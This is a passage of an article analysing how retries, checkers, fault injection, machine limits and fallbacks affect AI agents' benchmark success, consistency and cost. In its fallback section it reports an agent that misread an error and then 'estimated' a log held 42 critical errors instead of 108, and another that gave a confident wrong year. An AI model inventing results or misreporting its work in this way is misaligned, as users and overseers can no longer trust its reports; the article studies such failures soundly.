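Without retries, the checker slightly lowers the success rate because it rejects a few correct refunds, but it also rejects most of the wrong ones. Allowing three attempts raises the success rate to 0.80, but it also lets through more wrong refunds than a single checked attempt (0.17 against 0.12), because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong refund to pass the checker. Allowing more than three attempts changes almost nothing. About 17% of accepted refunds are wrong however many attempts the scaffold makes, and only a better agent or a better checker can reduce that share.

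Iyengar found a much larger loss from checking a single attempt in published runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model judged each patch. The agent solved 32.5% of the tasks when its single attempt was submitted unchecked, but only 25.1% when the attempt was submitted only if the judge accepted it, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method selected no checker for one attempt, a lenient one for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more.

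### Higher success with lower consistency

Now take a harder task, which the agent solves 20% of the time, and give the scaffold a perfect checker. The chance of success within m attempts is 1 − 0.8^m. Treat everything that happens inside the scaffold as one run, as an evaluator would, and apply the outcome-consistency formula (2p − 1)² with the new success rate in place of p:

| Attempts allowed | Success in one run | Outcome consistency | Success in three runs out of three |
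|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.832 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Outcome consistency is lowest when a run succeeds half the time, so retries that lift an agent's success rate on a task from 20% towards 100% first make it less consistent. With three attempts, the agent succeeds more than twice as often as with one, but is about as inconsistent as it could be. It needs eight attempts to pass an 80% success rate and regain its original consistency. For a task with a starting success rate above 50%, retries with a perfect checker only raise consistency.

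An airline would probably still prefer three attempts to one, since the chance of three successes in a row rises from under 1% to 12%. Someone who divides work between agents and people might not. A task that the agent fails four times in five can go straight to a person, but if retries raise the success rate to about half, a person has to check every result.

An imperfect checker can keep the agent's success rate near the level where outcome consistency is lowest. With the checker from the refund example, the success rate on this harder task can never exceed 44%, however many attempts the scaffold makes. At that limit, the other 56% of results are wrong answers that the checker accepted, and outcome consistency is about 0.01.

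### Tasks that always succeed or always fail

Retries make no difference on tasks that the agent always solves or never solves. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and the checker is perfect, allowing three attempts instead of one raises the success rate by (1 − p) − (1 − p)³. This gain is largest, at about 38 percentage points, when p is near 0.42. The benefit of retries on a whole benchmark therefore depends on how many of its tasks the agent solves only some of the time.

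ShellBench gives a good idea of how many do. Koc and colleagues averaged their results for three attempts under the same conditions over all scaffolds and effort levels. The table sets GPT-6 Astra's results beside those it would have if every task had the same 62.5% chance of success:

| | Measured | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| pass@3 | 75.1% | 94.7% |
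| pass^3 | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Mixed results in three runs | 26.3% | 70.3% |

Astra had mixed results in only about a quarter of the cases, and it failed all three times in another quarter. A scaffold with a perfect checker and up to three attempts would therefore have raised its success rate by about 13 points, rather than the 32 that the simple formula predicts, and all of that gain would have come from the mixed cases. By the formula of Rabanser and colleagues, Astra's outcome consistency is about 0.77, compared with 0.38 if all tasks were equally hard. Much of its measured consistency thus comes from tasks that are either easy or hard for it. Across all 59 pairings of a model with a scaffold, pass@1 was 44.4%, pass@3 was 61.2% and pass^3 was 28.2%, so a third of the cases were mixed.

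Some of this variation comes from the grading. When Koc and colleagues had the automated judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. A scaffold that used such a judge as its checker would sometimes accept an answer on the second attempt only because the judge's verdict had changed.

The same 75.1% is the pass@3 of an agent without retries, but it would be the pass@1 of an agent that made up to three attempts internally with a perfect checker. Two published scores can therefore differ by 13 points even when the model and its ability are identical. We can't tell from the data how consistent the retrying agent would be, because three of its runs could take nine attempts under the same conditions, and ShellBench has only three.

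Uneven difficulty shows up in other data too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, has an average success rate of 27% on Iyengar's set of 128 maths problems. If the problems were all equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Changing the agent doesn't always help either. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 submitted systems all failed the same 26 of the 500 tasks.

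### Checkers that accept wrong answers

pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among k attempts. With thousands of attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces at least one right answer to 98% of the maths problems, but choosing its most common answer gets only about 43% of them right. A retrying agent that relies on an imperfect checker will land somewhere below its pass@k, and the gap can be large.

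Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs accepted after retries were wrong, using short programming problems. They let models submit attempts until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted program worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For several of these models, the share of wrong programs was so high that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

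The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. The formula above gives a fixed share for a single task, but the share can rise across tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent faces two tasks, with success chances of 90% and 10%, and uses the checker from the refund example. After one attempt at each, 24% of accepted answers are wrong. With up to ten attempts at each, 38% are wrong. The easy task usually passes on the first attempt, so nearly all the extra acceptances come from the hard task, where an accepted answer is much more likely to be wrong than right. Average success rises by 14 percentage points, while the share of tasks that end in an accepted wrong answer rises by 23.

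Stroebl and colleagues then gave each right answer a value of 1 and each accepted wrong answer a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they treated computing as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

On a single task with a known chance of success, a limit of five makes no sense, because the expected value of an accepted answer is the same on every attempt. The scaffold should either keep retrying until an answer is accepted or never start. For the refund agent, retrying is worthwhile as long as a wrong refund costs less than 4.75 times what a right one is worth. A limit becomes useful when the task's difficulty is unknown, because repeated rejections suggest that it is hard.

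These experiments used older models and plain code generation, and the ordinary tests never rejected a right answer. Iyengar's more recent analysis covers language models as checkers, which sometimes do reject right answers. Eight models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. On average, they accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones.

Asking the judges more often did not help. When Iyengar used the majority of nine verdicts instead of one, acceptance rose to 96% for right answers and 53% for wrong ones. At least six of the eight judges accepted the same third of the wrong answers, so more verdicts mostly repeated the error. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, however, using nine verdicts instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 1 to 5 points, depending on the number of attempts.

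A checker's error rate also depends on the model it checks. On one of the programming benchmarks, the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two results concern different ratios. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong, but its mistakes are harder to catch. An engineer who upgrades the model and keeps the checker should therefore measure f again.

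### Showing the model its own error

When a call fails, most scaffolds add the failed call and the error message to the conversation and ask the model to continue. Gumaan (2026) tested this in *Feedback That Backfires* on six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and found that it made them more likely to repeat the failed call, even though the error message describes what went wrong.

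Gumaan wrote tool calls with realistic mistakes, such as a missing argument or a misspelt tool name, and compared how likely each model was to write the same call before and after the call had failed. Among four possible actions, the average chance of choosing the faulty call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. 83% of the effect remained, which suggests that the models were mainly copying text in front of them.

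Replacing the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect on repetition. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not reduce the effect. Deleting the failed attempt and restarting from a clean conversation led to the most repetition, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats, but did not change task success. The repeats occurred because the models always chose their most likely output, so the same text produced the same mistake.

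Yang recommends exactly that clean restart. In Yang's model, a failed attempt stays in the conversation and lowers the chance of success from p₀ on the first attempt to p₁ on every later one, so that success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1))

Verdent, a coding agent, solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's formula fits the result if later attempts succeed only 11% of the time.

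That fit proves very little, because Yang chose one unknown to match one number. Uneven difficulty could explain the whole gap, because the tasks left after a first attempt are mostly hard ones, so later attempts would fail more often even with a clean conversation. Yang reports even larger gaps for two agents that started afresh on each attempt. One solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, against a prediction of 86.7%, and the other solved 44.1%, against a prediction of 79.0%. Yang attributes those gaps to uneven difficulty but doesn't apply the same explanation to Verdent.

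The two recommendations are compatible. A clean restart helps only if the new attempt can turn out differently, which requires some randomness in the model's choices or a change in what it reads. Gumaan advises changing the conversation after a failure and removing the failed call from it. It is unknown whether large models copy their failed calls as readily, but the effect may well be weaker in them, since copying was less of a problem in the larger of the six models.

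Feedback that describes what remains to be done can also help a capable model. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks in desktop and business software. Whenever an agent reported that it had finished, a second model reviewed the screenshots. If something was missing, the second model described it and the agent continued. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate rose from 11.5% to 14.0%, but that is only five more tasks and could be chance.

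### Retry loops

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call with the same arguments and the same result, so the step adds no information. In its example, an agent counting groups of servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server three times but never marks the server it finds as visited, so it gets the same one each time.

Loops are common in some settings. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports that one agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks in a text simulation, 64 of 100 map-reading tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks. It failed 30 of those 44 household tasks, 61 of the 64 map-reading tasks and 44 of the 51 cooking tasks. Loop rates are hard to compare across papers because each paper counts loops differently. *DeLoop* counts the first repeat, *Stop Going in Circles* counts from the third occurrence of an action in the same situation, and *Improving Methodologies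 for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires the same call three times in a row.

Aggarwal and colleagues found the clearest difference between successful and failed runs. Gemini 3 Flash spent 78% of its steps in failed runs retrying actions that had had no effect, compared with 39% in successful runs, so repetition was common even when the agent succeeded. A language model labelled the steps. The comparison can't show whether retries cause failures, because hard tasks produce more of both.

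Some agents recover from loops. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), in which models navigate between Wikipedia pages, reports that Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy tasks but recovered in 62% of those cases. On medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of cases and Llama in 17%. On the hardest tasks, several models returned to the same page six times or more. How often an agent loops is therefore a poor guide to how often it fails, unless the recovery rate is also reported.

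*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a few standard guards that engineers use to limit loops. The scaffold can cap the number of steps, stop when the same call appears too many times, or step in when nothing has changed for a while. Each guard can also end a run that was going well. For example, an agent waiting for a slow job has good reason to check the job's status ten times and get the same reply. A guard saves money in any case, but it raises the success rate only if the scaffold does something different after stopping a loop.

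*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports an automated scan of 6,549 agent projects that found 68 loops without a reliable limit, in 47 projects. In one of these projects, the scaffold keeps asking the model for a plan until the reply has the right format. If the model never gets the format right, the program runs indefinitely and the bill keeps growing.

### Variable cost

Retries also make an agent's cost less predictable. In the refund example, the scaffold stops after one attempt in 69% of runs, after two in 21%, and after three in 10%. The average is 1.4 attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.66. The retries raise outcome consistency from 0.04 to 0.36. But if every attempt costs the same and takes the same time, they lower resource consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, from a perfect 1 to 0.63.

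The most expensive runs are often failures, because a failed run uses every attempt it has. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, many failed runs continued until they reached the 500-step limit. When the researchers raised the limit to 2,000 steps and removed a $5 spending cap, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 3.0% to 27.5% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 7.5% to 11.5%. Runs then cost $16 to $18 on average, and each Gemini success cost roughly $140, counting the failed runs.

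In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted attempt cost 5% to 25% less than always making a fixed number of attempts, with the same success rate.

Price differences between models also complicate comparisons. Koc and colleagues estimate that an average ShellBench run costs $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra. The two models' pass rates are about a percentage point apart. Three attempts with Sol would cost about half as much as one with Astra, not counting the cost of a checker.

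### Payments and other actions that cannot be undone

All the arithmetic so far assumes that a failed attempt has no lasting effects. This is true in a benchmark because the evaluation harness resets the database before every run. An airline can't reset its database after a failed attempt, so a pass@3 from separate benchmark runs may overstate what retries would achieve in practice.

When a refund request times out, it may never have arrived, or the refund may have been paid and the confirmation lost. Suppose that 2% of refund requests time out and that half of those refunds have been paid. A scaffold that resends each timed-out request will pay about one customer in a hundred twice. Retrying a database query that only reads data would be harmless because it changes nothing.

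Rerunning the whole task is also risky because the checker may look at the result only after the agent has acted. In the refund example, the agent issues an average of 0.4 wrong refunds per task with one attempt and 0.56 with up to three, even though the checker rejects most of them. The checker also rejects 5% of the correct refunds, and the next attempt may then pay the customer again.

Agents can't be relied on to notice when a retry is dangerous. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues that agents operating software through its screens treat a "Confirm Delete" button like a "Next" button, and that typed commands are even riskier because many take effect at once and can't be reversed. On one ShellBench task about freight bills, 214 of 531 submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Retries did not cause those errors, but an agent that misses a duplicate in its records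 may also miss one it has just created by retrying. None of the retry experiments above counted duplicated actions, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

The usual protection is to give each intended payment a unique reference number, so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same number. The number must be tied to the booking or the customer's request. If the scaffold generates a new one for every attempt, the payment system treats a rerun of the task as a new payment.

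## How do hidden retries, time limits and machine limits distort robustness tests?

Simulated tools rarely fail, so ordinary benchmark runs seldom test how an agent handles a timeout or a lost confirmation. Evaluators therefore cause failures on purpose, a technique called fault injection that engineers have used on hardware since the 1970s. The scores depend heavily on the test software, which people rarely mention when quoting them. If this software repairs a fault before it reaches the model, the agent gets credit for a recovery it did not make. Limits on time and memory can lower the score by stopping an agent that was about to succeed.

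### Where the fault enters

A simple fault test of the refund agent has four steps:

1. The evaluator picks a place to intercept calls, such as the connection between the scaffold and the booking database.
2. She picks the faults and their frequency, for example a timeout on 20% of queries.
3. She decides whether each fault is transient, lasting only a moment, or permanent.
4. She runs the same tasks with and without the faults and calculates the fault robustness.

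The point where an evaluator injects faults affects how many failures reach the model, because each call passes through a scaffold between the model and the database. Suppose the scaffold sends each query up to three times before it reports an error to the model, and the evaluator sets a fault rate of 20%. If she injects the faults at the database, below the retry code, and each attempt fails independently, the model receives an error on only 0.8% of its queries (0.2³). If she injects them above the retry code, on the way back to the model, it receives an error on 20% of its queries, which is 25 times as many at the same fault rate.

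Both tests are useful. Injecting failures below the retry code tests how the whole agent, including its scaffold, handles an unreliable database. Injecting them above the retry code tests what the model does after the retries run out. The results are misleading if the evaluator does not report which test she ran, or if the test software contains retry code that the airline's agent will not have.

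Retry code is also easy to overlook because the library a program uses to call a model often retries failed requests automatically. Anthropic's library, for example, resends a failed request up to twice by default before returning an error to the scaffold. A scaffold that makes three attempts can therefore send nine requests for one model call.

### A 20% fault rate that becomes 2%

Rabanser and colleagues published their fault-injection procedure in enough detail to calculate how many faults reach the model. Their injector wraps the agent's tool calls and its requests to outside services. According to their pseudocode, it handles each call as follows:

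1. With a chance of 20%, it selects the call for a fault. Otherwise the call goes through normally.
2. It picks the type of fault at random. Timeouts make up 30% of faults, server errors 25%, refusals because of too many requests 20%, and network failures 15%. The other 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty responses.
3. It makes up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. After each failed attempt it waits briefly.
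4. If an attempt succeeds, it carries out the call and returns the real result. If all three fail, it returns the fault.

A fault reaches the model only if the injector selects the call and all three recovery attempts fail. The chance of that is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

so the model sees a failure on 2.1% of calls rather than 20%. The chance that a run contains at least one visible failure depends on the number of calls:

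| Calls in the run | With the recovery attempts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 67% |
| 10 | 19% | 89% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 50 | 65% | over 99.9% |

These percentages are calculated from the pseudocode, not measured. Rabanser and colleagues describe the procedure differently in the accompanying text, where they write that "the agent may retry the operation". This could mean that the model sees each error and chooses whether to try again. Then a run with 20 calls would show the model about four errors rather than 0.4, and a high score would be much better evidence of recovery. The study's software is public, and counting the errors that reached the models would show whether this reading is correct.

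If the pseudocode is right, the injector also repairs faults that ordinary retry code would miss. A truncated list of bookings raises no error, so most scaffolds would pass it to the model as if it were complete. Because the injector caused the damage, it can replace the damaged response with the real one. Incomplete, malformed and empty responses would then reach the model on only about 0.2% of calls, too few to show how well agents detect bad data.

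### What a near-perfect score shows

Most agents in the study scored close to 1 for fault robustness. Princeton University lists a score of 1.00 for eight of the fifteen agents, including the tracker's least accurate agent, which solves 16.7% of its tasks.

Let v be the chance that a run contains a visible failure, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that such a failure ruins. If visible failures are equally common in easy and hard tasks, then

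fault robustness = 1 − v × d

Suppose an agent scores 0.95 on runs of 20 calls. Without hidden recovery, it sees a failure in 99% of runs (v = 0.99) and fails about one in twenty of those (d ≈ 0.05). With hidden recovery, it sees a failure in 35% of runs (v = 0.35) and fails about one in seven of those (d = 0.14). On runs of only five calls, an agent with hidden recovery could fail half the runs in which it saw a failure and still score 0.95.

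The high scores are still some evidence that agents can recover from visible failures. If every visible failure had ruined the run, an agent that makes 20 calls would have scored about 0.65, and most did far better. The agent that scored 0.62 on GAIA is harder to explain. Even if every visible failure had ruined a run, its runs would have needed about 23 calls each for the score to fall that low. Either its runs were long, or something other than visible faults lowered its accuracy.

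The airline test has only 26 tasks, which makes the scores even less precise. In a single pass through them, one extra failure lowers the score by about 0.05 for an agent with 80% accuracy and by about 0.19 for an agent with 20% accuracy. Scores are also capped at 1, so an agent that happens to do better with faults than without them gets a perfect score.

Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* reports a fault robustness of 1.000 for that model on the airline tasks, although the model solves only 20.5% of them. The few tasks it can solve may also be short, so fewer faults would occur during them. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that an old model handles broken tools as well as a new one.

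### Faults that the model does see

*ReliabilityBench* uses a fault injector with no hidden recovery loop. For faults that a retry could fix, the injector skips the tool and returns an error message directly to the agent. For other faults, it runs the tool and alters the response. The main experiment uses a fault level of 0.2. If this means a fault on a fifth of calls, the agent sees roughly ten times as many failures as it would under the pseudocode of Rabanser and colleagues. Comparing the two studies' stated fault levels would not reveal this difference.

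The *ReliabilityBench* experiment is small, with 20 tasks, each run twice under every combination of conditions. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, so it is more useful for showing how methods differ than for judging current agents.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly permanent faults, which no retry can fix. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To choose the faults, the researchers collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public MCP projects and used a language model to classify the failures that developers described. About 91% were permanent, 8% were intermittent, and under 1% were transient.

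They then ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three scaffolds on 25 tasks. Another language model scored the results out of ten. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them. Agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and scaffold, so they usually returned an answer, but the answers were much worse on average.

The ratio of 3.23 to 8.08 is 0.40, far below the scores of 0.95 and above in the Princeton study. The two studies differ in models, tasks and scoring, but the kind of fault probably matters a great deal too. According to its pseudocode, the Princeton injector repairs 89.5% of its own faults. With the mix of faults that Iannillo and colleagues used, retries could repair at most about 9%, no matter how many were allowed.

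An airline can't use either mix to predict which faults it will see. Iannillo and colleagues warn that public bug reports over-represent persistent faults, presumably because few people report a timeout that went away by itself. Their data also measures each kind of fault's share of reported failures, not how often calls fail in practice. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that actually occurred were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the faults that retries are meant to fix.

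The same injection settings can also expose different agents to different numbers of faults. In this experiment, the scaffold that plans several tool calls in each round encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for the OpenAI Agents SDK. LangChain's score fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points less than the other two scores, but the researchers call this difference suggestive, and the evidence for it is borderline. The difference could also reflect both the number of faults and how each scaffold handles them.

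Some agents encountered no faults because they never used a tool. In one run on a unit-conversion task, the larger model did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. In total, 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection on contained no fault. Excluding these runs increases the drop in the average score from 60% to 67%.

### Experiments that vary the retries

The cleanest way to measure the effect of retries is to change only the retry code and keep the model, tasks and faults the same, but few published experiments come close to doing this.

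*AgentCheck* (2026) reruns the same tests on a Llama model, the weakest agent in the study, with and without several protective wrappers. Retries gave the clearest gains, but only when the tool failed to run. In one case, the agent had glossed over an injected timeout. A retry restored the tool's response, and all the failed checks then passed.

Faults in the data itself were much harder to fix. On one such fault, a wrapper that checks the structure of responses raised successes from 1 in 10 trials to 4 in 10, and all the wrappers together raised them to 7 in 10. Results on three other data faults barely improved. Handling those faults requires abilities such as reasoning about dates or remembering earlier calls, which repeating a call doesn't provide. With ten trials per fault, the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

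*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compares two ways of retrying. In a non-atomic failure, a call reports an error even though the action partly or wholly succeeded, as when a refund goes through but its confirmation is lost. One version of the agent repeats the failed call immediately. The other first checks whether the action took effect and repeats the call only if it did not. Both use the same Gemini Flash-Lite model and allow one retry.

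As the title indicates, checking first improved reliability, but the comparison changes more than the retry code because each version also has its own instructions. The simpler version's instructions tell the agent to leave out the unique reference numbers that would protect against duplicate actions, so the gain over a scaffold that uses them could be smaller. The checking also happens inside the wrapper, and the model never sees ambiguous results, so any improvement comes from the scaffold rather than the model's judgement.

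In *CAX-Agent* (2026), the scaffold limits how many times an agent may try to repair a failed engineering simulation. One strategy applies fixed rules and allows two attempts in total. Another has a language model read the error log and rewrite the script, with up to four attempts. A difference in their results could come from the repair method or from the extra attempts. The simulations fail without injected faults, so the comparison concerns mistakes in the agent's scripts more than unreliable tools.

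AgentChaos, a software kit with 65 fault settings, has the largest set of faults. Its developers tested five agent systems with four models on seven benchmarks and report that the faults lowered pass@1 by up to 50 percentage points. They compare whole systems, so retry code is only one of many differences between the agents.

Of these experiments, only *AgentCheck*'s directly compares the same model with and without retries. It measures how many checks pass, not whether repeated runs agree.

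### Retries and time limits in the evaluation harness

Even in tests without injected faults, Rabanser and colleagues allowed up to three retries, with increasing waits, whenever a request to an outside service failed temporarily. This is sensible for comparing models, since an outage at one provider would otherwise count against its model. But the published consistency is that of an agent with these retries. An airline that used the same model and scaffold without them would see more failed runs.

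The two kinds of retry might also stack. If the general retries sit above the fault injector and send each call through it again, a fault would persist only if four rounds of hidden recovery all failed. By the pseudocode's arithmetic, that would happen about once in five million calls (0.021⁴). The order of the layers depends on the software, and it needs checking because the effect could be this large.

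The study also stopped runs after ten minutes on GAIA and five minutes on the airline tasks. A time limit can turn small differences in speed into large differences in success. Suppose an agent would always solve a task without a time limit, taking 4.5 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of half a minute and times that follow a bell curve. A five-minute limit stops 16% of its runs, and its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.47. If the provider's servers become 10% slower while the model stays the same, the limit stops 46% of the runs and consistency falls almost to zero.

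Retries also use up the time allowed for a task. If each request hangs for a minute before the harness gives up, the original request and three retries take four minutes of a five-minute limit. The agent recovers from the fault but runs out of time to finish the task.

Injected faults often leave out the delays that real faults can cause. According to the Princeton test's pseudocode, a simulated timeout adds at most 0.6 seconds of waiting, because the injector reports a timeout without making the agent wait through one. The test can therefore show how an agent responds to a timeout message, but not what happens when real timeouts use up its time.

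Iannillo and colleagues included long delays and calls that never return among their faults, and limited each run to 50 minutes. Under faults, the larger model failed to complete 20 runs, 18 of them because they reached the time limit, and the smaller model failed to complete 10. The larger model wrote longer outputs, and both models ran on ordinary Apple computers, where larger models usually run more slowly. Its lower completion rate may therefore partly reflect speed, and it might have looked more robust on faster hardware.

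Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that pass rates in everyday testing varied with the time of day, probably because model calls slow down when traffic is heavy. The company has not formally measured this effect.

### Machine limits

Anthropic measured the effect of memory and processing power by changing only those two things in an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This benchmark consists of command-line tasks and comes with a recommended amount of each resource for every task. Each run takes place in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer.

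Anthropic's own scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the recommended resources but shut it down as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's system let containers briefly exceed that limit.

To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same software under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all. The infrastructure-error rate fell at every step. These are the results at both extremes and at three times the recommended amount:

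| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The drop in crashes cannot fully explain why the agent succeeded more often. Between the first two settings, crashes fell by 3.7 points but success hardly changed, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between the last two, crashes fell by 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than half of that gain must have had another cause.

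According to Anthropic, some approaches, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests, only work with plenty of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-analysis tools. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A memory limit can therefore change which of two models looks better, as well as how often each succeeds.

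If an agent succeeds in 50% of all runs and 5.8% crash, leaving out the crashed runs raises its score to 53%. This assumes that the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others, but Anthropic found that most would have failed. Automatically rerunning them would avoid the assumption, but it would give the agent a second attempt whenever its first approach used too much memory. A retry in an identical container may also crash in the same way.

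The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory settings, and success was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, though its size varied. The company did not test other developers' models rigorously.

Because of these results, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the machine settings are known to match. The reported figures measure average success, but a tight memory limit could also affect consistency. If an agent installs the large packages in one run and writes its own code in the next, the first run would fail and the second might pass. With more memory, both could succeed. The ten runs of each SWE-bench problem would be enough to check whether this happens.

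## How should fallbacks and decisions to give up be scored?

When retries run out, a scaffold can fall back on another tool, another model or a safe default such as queueing a refund. It can also abstain or hand the task to a person. A benchmark that records only whether the agent completed the task scores both a queued refund and a refund to the wrong customer as zero.

The simplest fallback is a backup tool. Suppose the main database stays unreachable in 5% of runs, and a backup copy has the right booking 90% of the time. Without the backup, 5% of runs end in a visible error. With it, 99.5% of runs find the right booking, and the other 0.5% find a wrong or outdated one without any error message. The agent succeeds more often and more consistently, but its remaining failures are harder to notice. The backup doesn't help if both copies sit on the same server, because they fail together.

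The table sets out what one would expect from each fallback. These are deductions, not measurements.

| Fallback | Success | Repeatability | Cost | Severity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tool | Rises if the tools fail at different times | Usually rises, but falls if the tools return different data | Usually small | Bad data may go unnoticed |
| Another model | Rises if the second model can do the task | May fall if only some runs switch | The second model's bill, plus any wasted work | Depends on the second model |
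| Safe default | Usually counts as a failure | Rises if the same problem always triggers it | Small, but someone must finish the job | Low if the default suits the task |
| Abstention | Falls whenever the agent would have been right | Rises if the agent always abstains on the same tasks | Saves the rest of the run, but the task remains undone | Low, unless the task is urgent |

Whether a default is safe depends on the task. Queueing a refund overnight does little harm, but queueing the cancellation of a flight that leaves tonight could cost the customer the whole fare.

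### Retry, fallback and replay in MiroFlow

Su, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *MiroFlow*, describe an open-source research agent that applies a "retry-fallback-replay" strategy to every model call and tool call. It works roughly like this:

1. The scaffold makes the call with a time limit and, if it fails, repeats it a limited number of times.
2. If the retries fail, the scaffold switches to a redundant tool or function. The agent's own logic stays the same.
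3. The researchers name replay as the last part of the strategy but do not define it where they describe it. MiroFlow keeps logs and checkpoints, so replay probably means rerunning recorded steps.
4. If an error still remains, the scaffold turns it into a short message that tells the model what kind of failure occurred and where.

The last step matters because models often misread raw errors. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tried to upload a script but left out the file's location, so the script never arrived. The agent took the error to mean that the log file it was meant to analyse was unreadable or empty. It then "estimated" that the log contained 42 critical errors, when it contained 108. A backup tool would not have helped, because the agent had made the mistake itself.

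A chain of fallbacks can also end in a confident wrong answer. Another agent had to find the latest year written in an image on a web page. The site was down and the alternative sources blocked access, so the agent relied on a text description and answered 1834, a year the description mentioned. The right answer was 1927. Each switch was reasonable, but the agent should have abstained because the text description couldn't show what was written in the image.

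Fallbacks can also make runs differ when nothing breaks. In two attempts at the same question, an agent found different versions of the same scientific paper. One version had only 28 references, and the question required the 29th. A scaffold that switches sources between runs could cause the same kind of disagreement.

Su and colleagues tested the strategy by removing it. They ran MiroFlow with GPT-5 on GAIA:

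| Version | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full MiroFlow | 71.9% | 1.21 points |
| Without the retry mechanism | 69.0% | 1.70 points |

The researchers call the whole strategy the "retry mechanism", so this test may have removed the fallbacks along with the retries. None of their main experiments removes only the fallbacks, so how much the fallbacks contribute is unknown.

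The evidence for greater stability is also weak. If each figure rests on three runs, the paper's default, a gap this large between the standard deviations would arise by chance about one time in three. The evidence for the 2.9-point gain in average score is somewhat stronger, but still borderline. A stable average also does not prove that the agent is consistent on individual tasks.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues replaced MiroFlow's default tools with open-source ones, and the average score fell only from 71.9% to 70.3%, which gives a rough idea of how much switching to good backup tools lowers the score. A scaffold that used the open-source tools only as backups would presumably lose less, because it would need them for only a few calls.

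### When a second model answers

If a system falls back to another model, its published score may reflect the work of both. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to the news site The Decoder, Fable 5 has extra safeguards for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its outputs). When a filter flags a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Because the subject of the request triggers this fallback, it can happen even when every tool and server is working.

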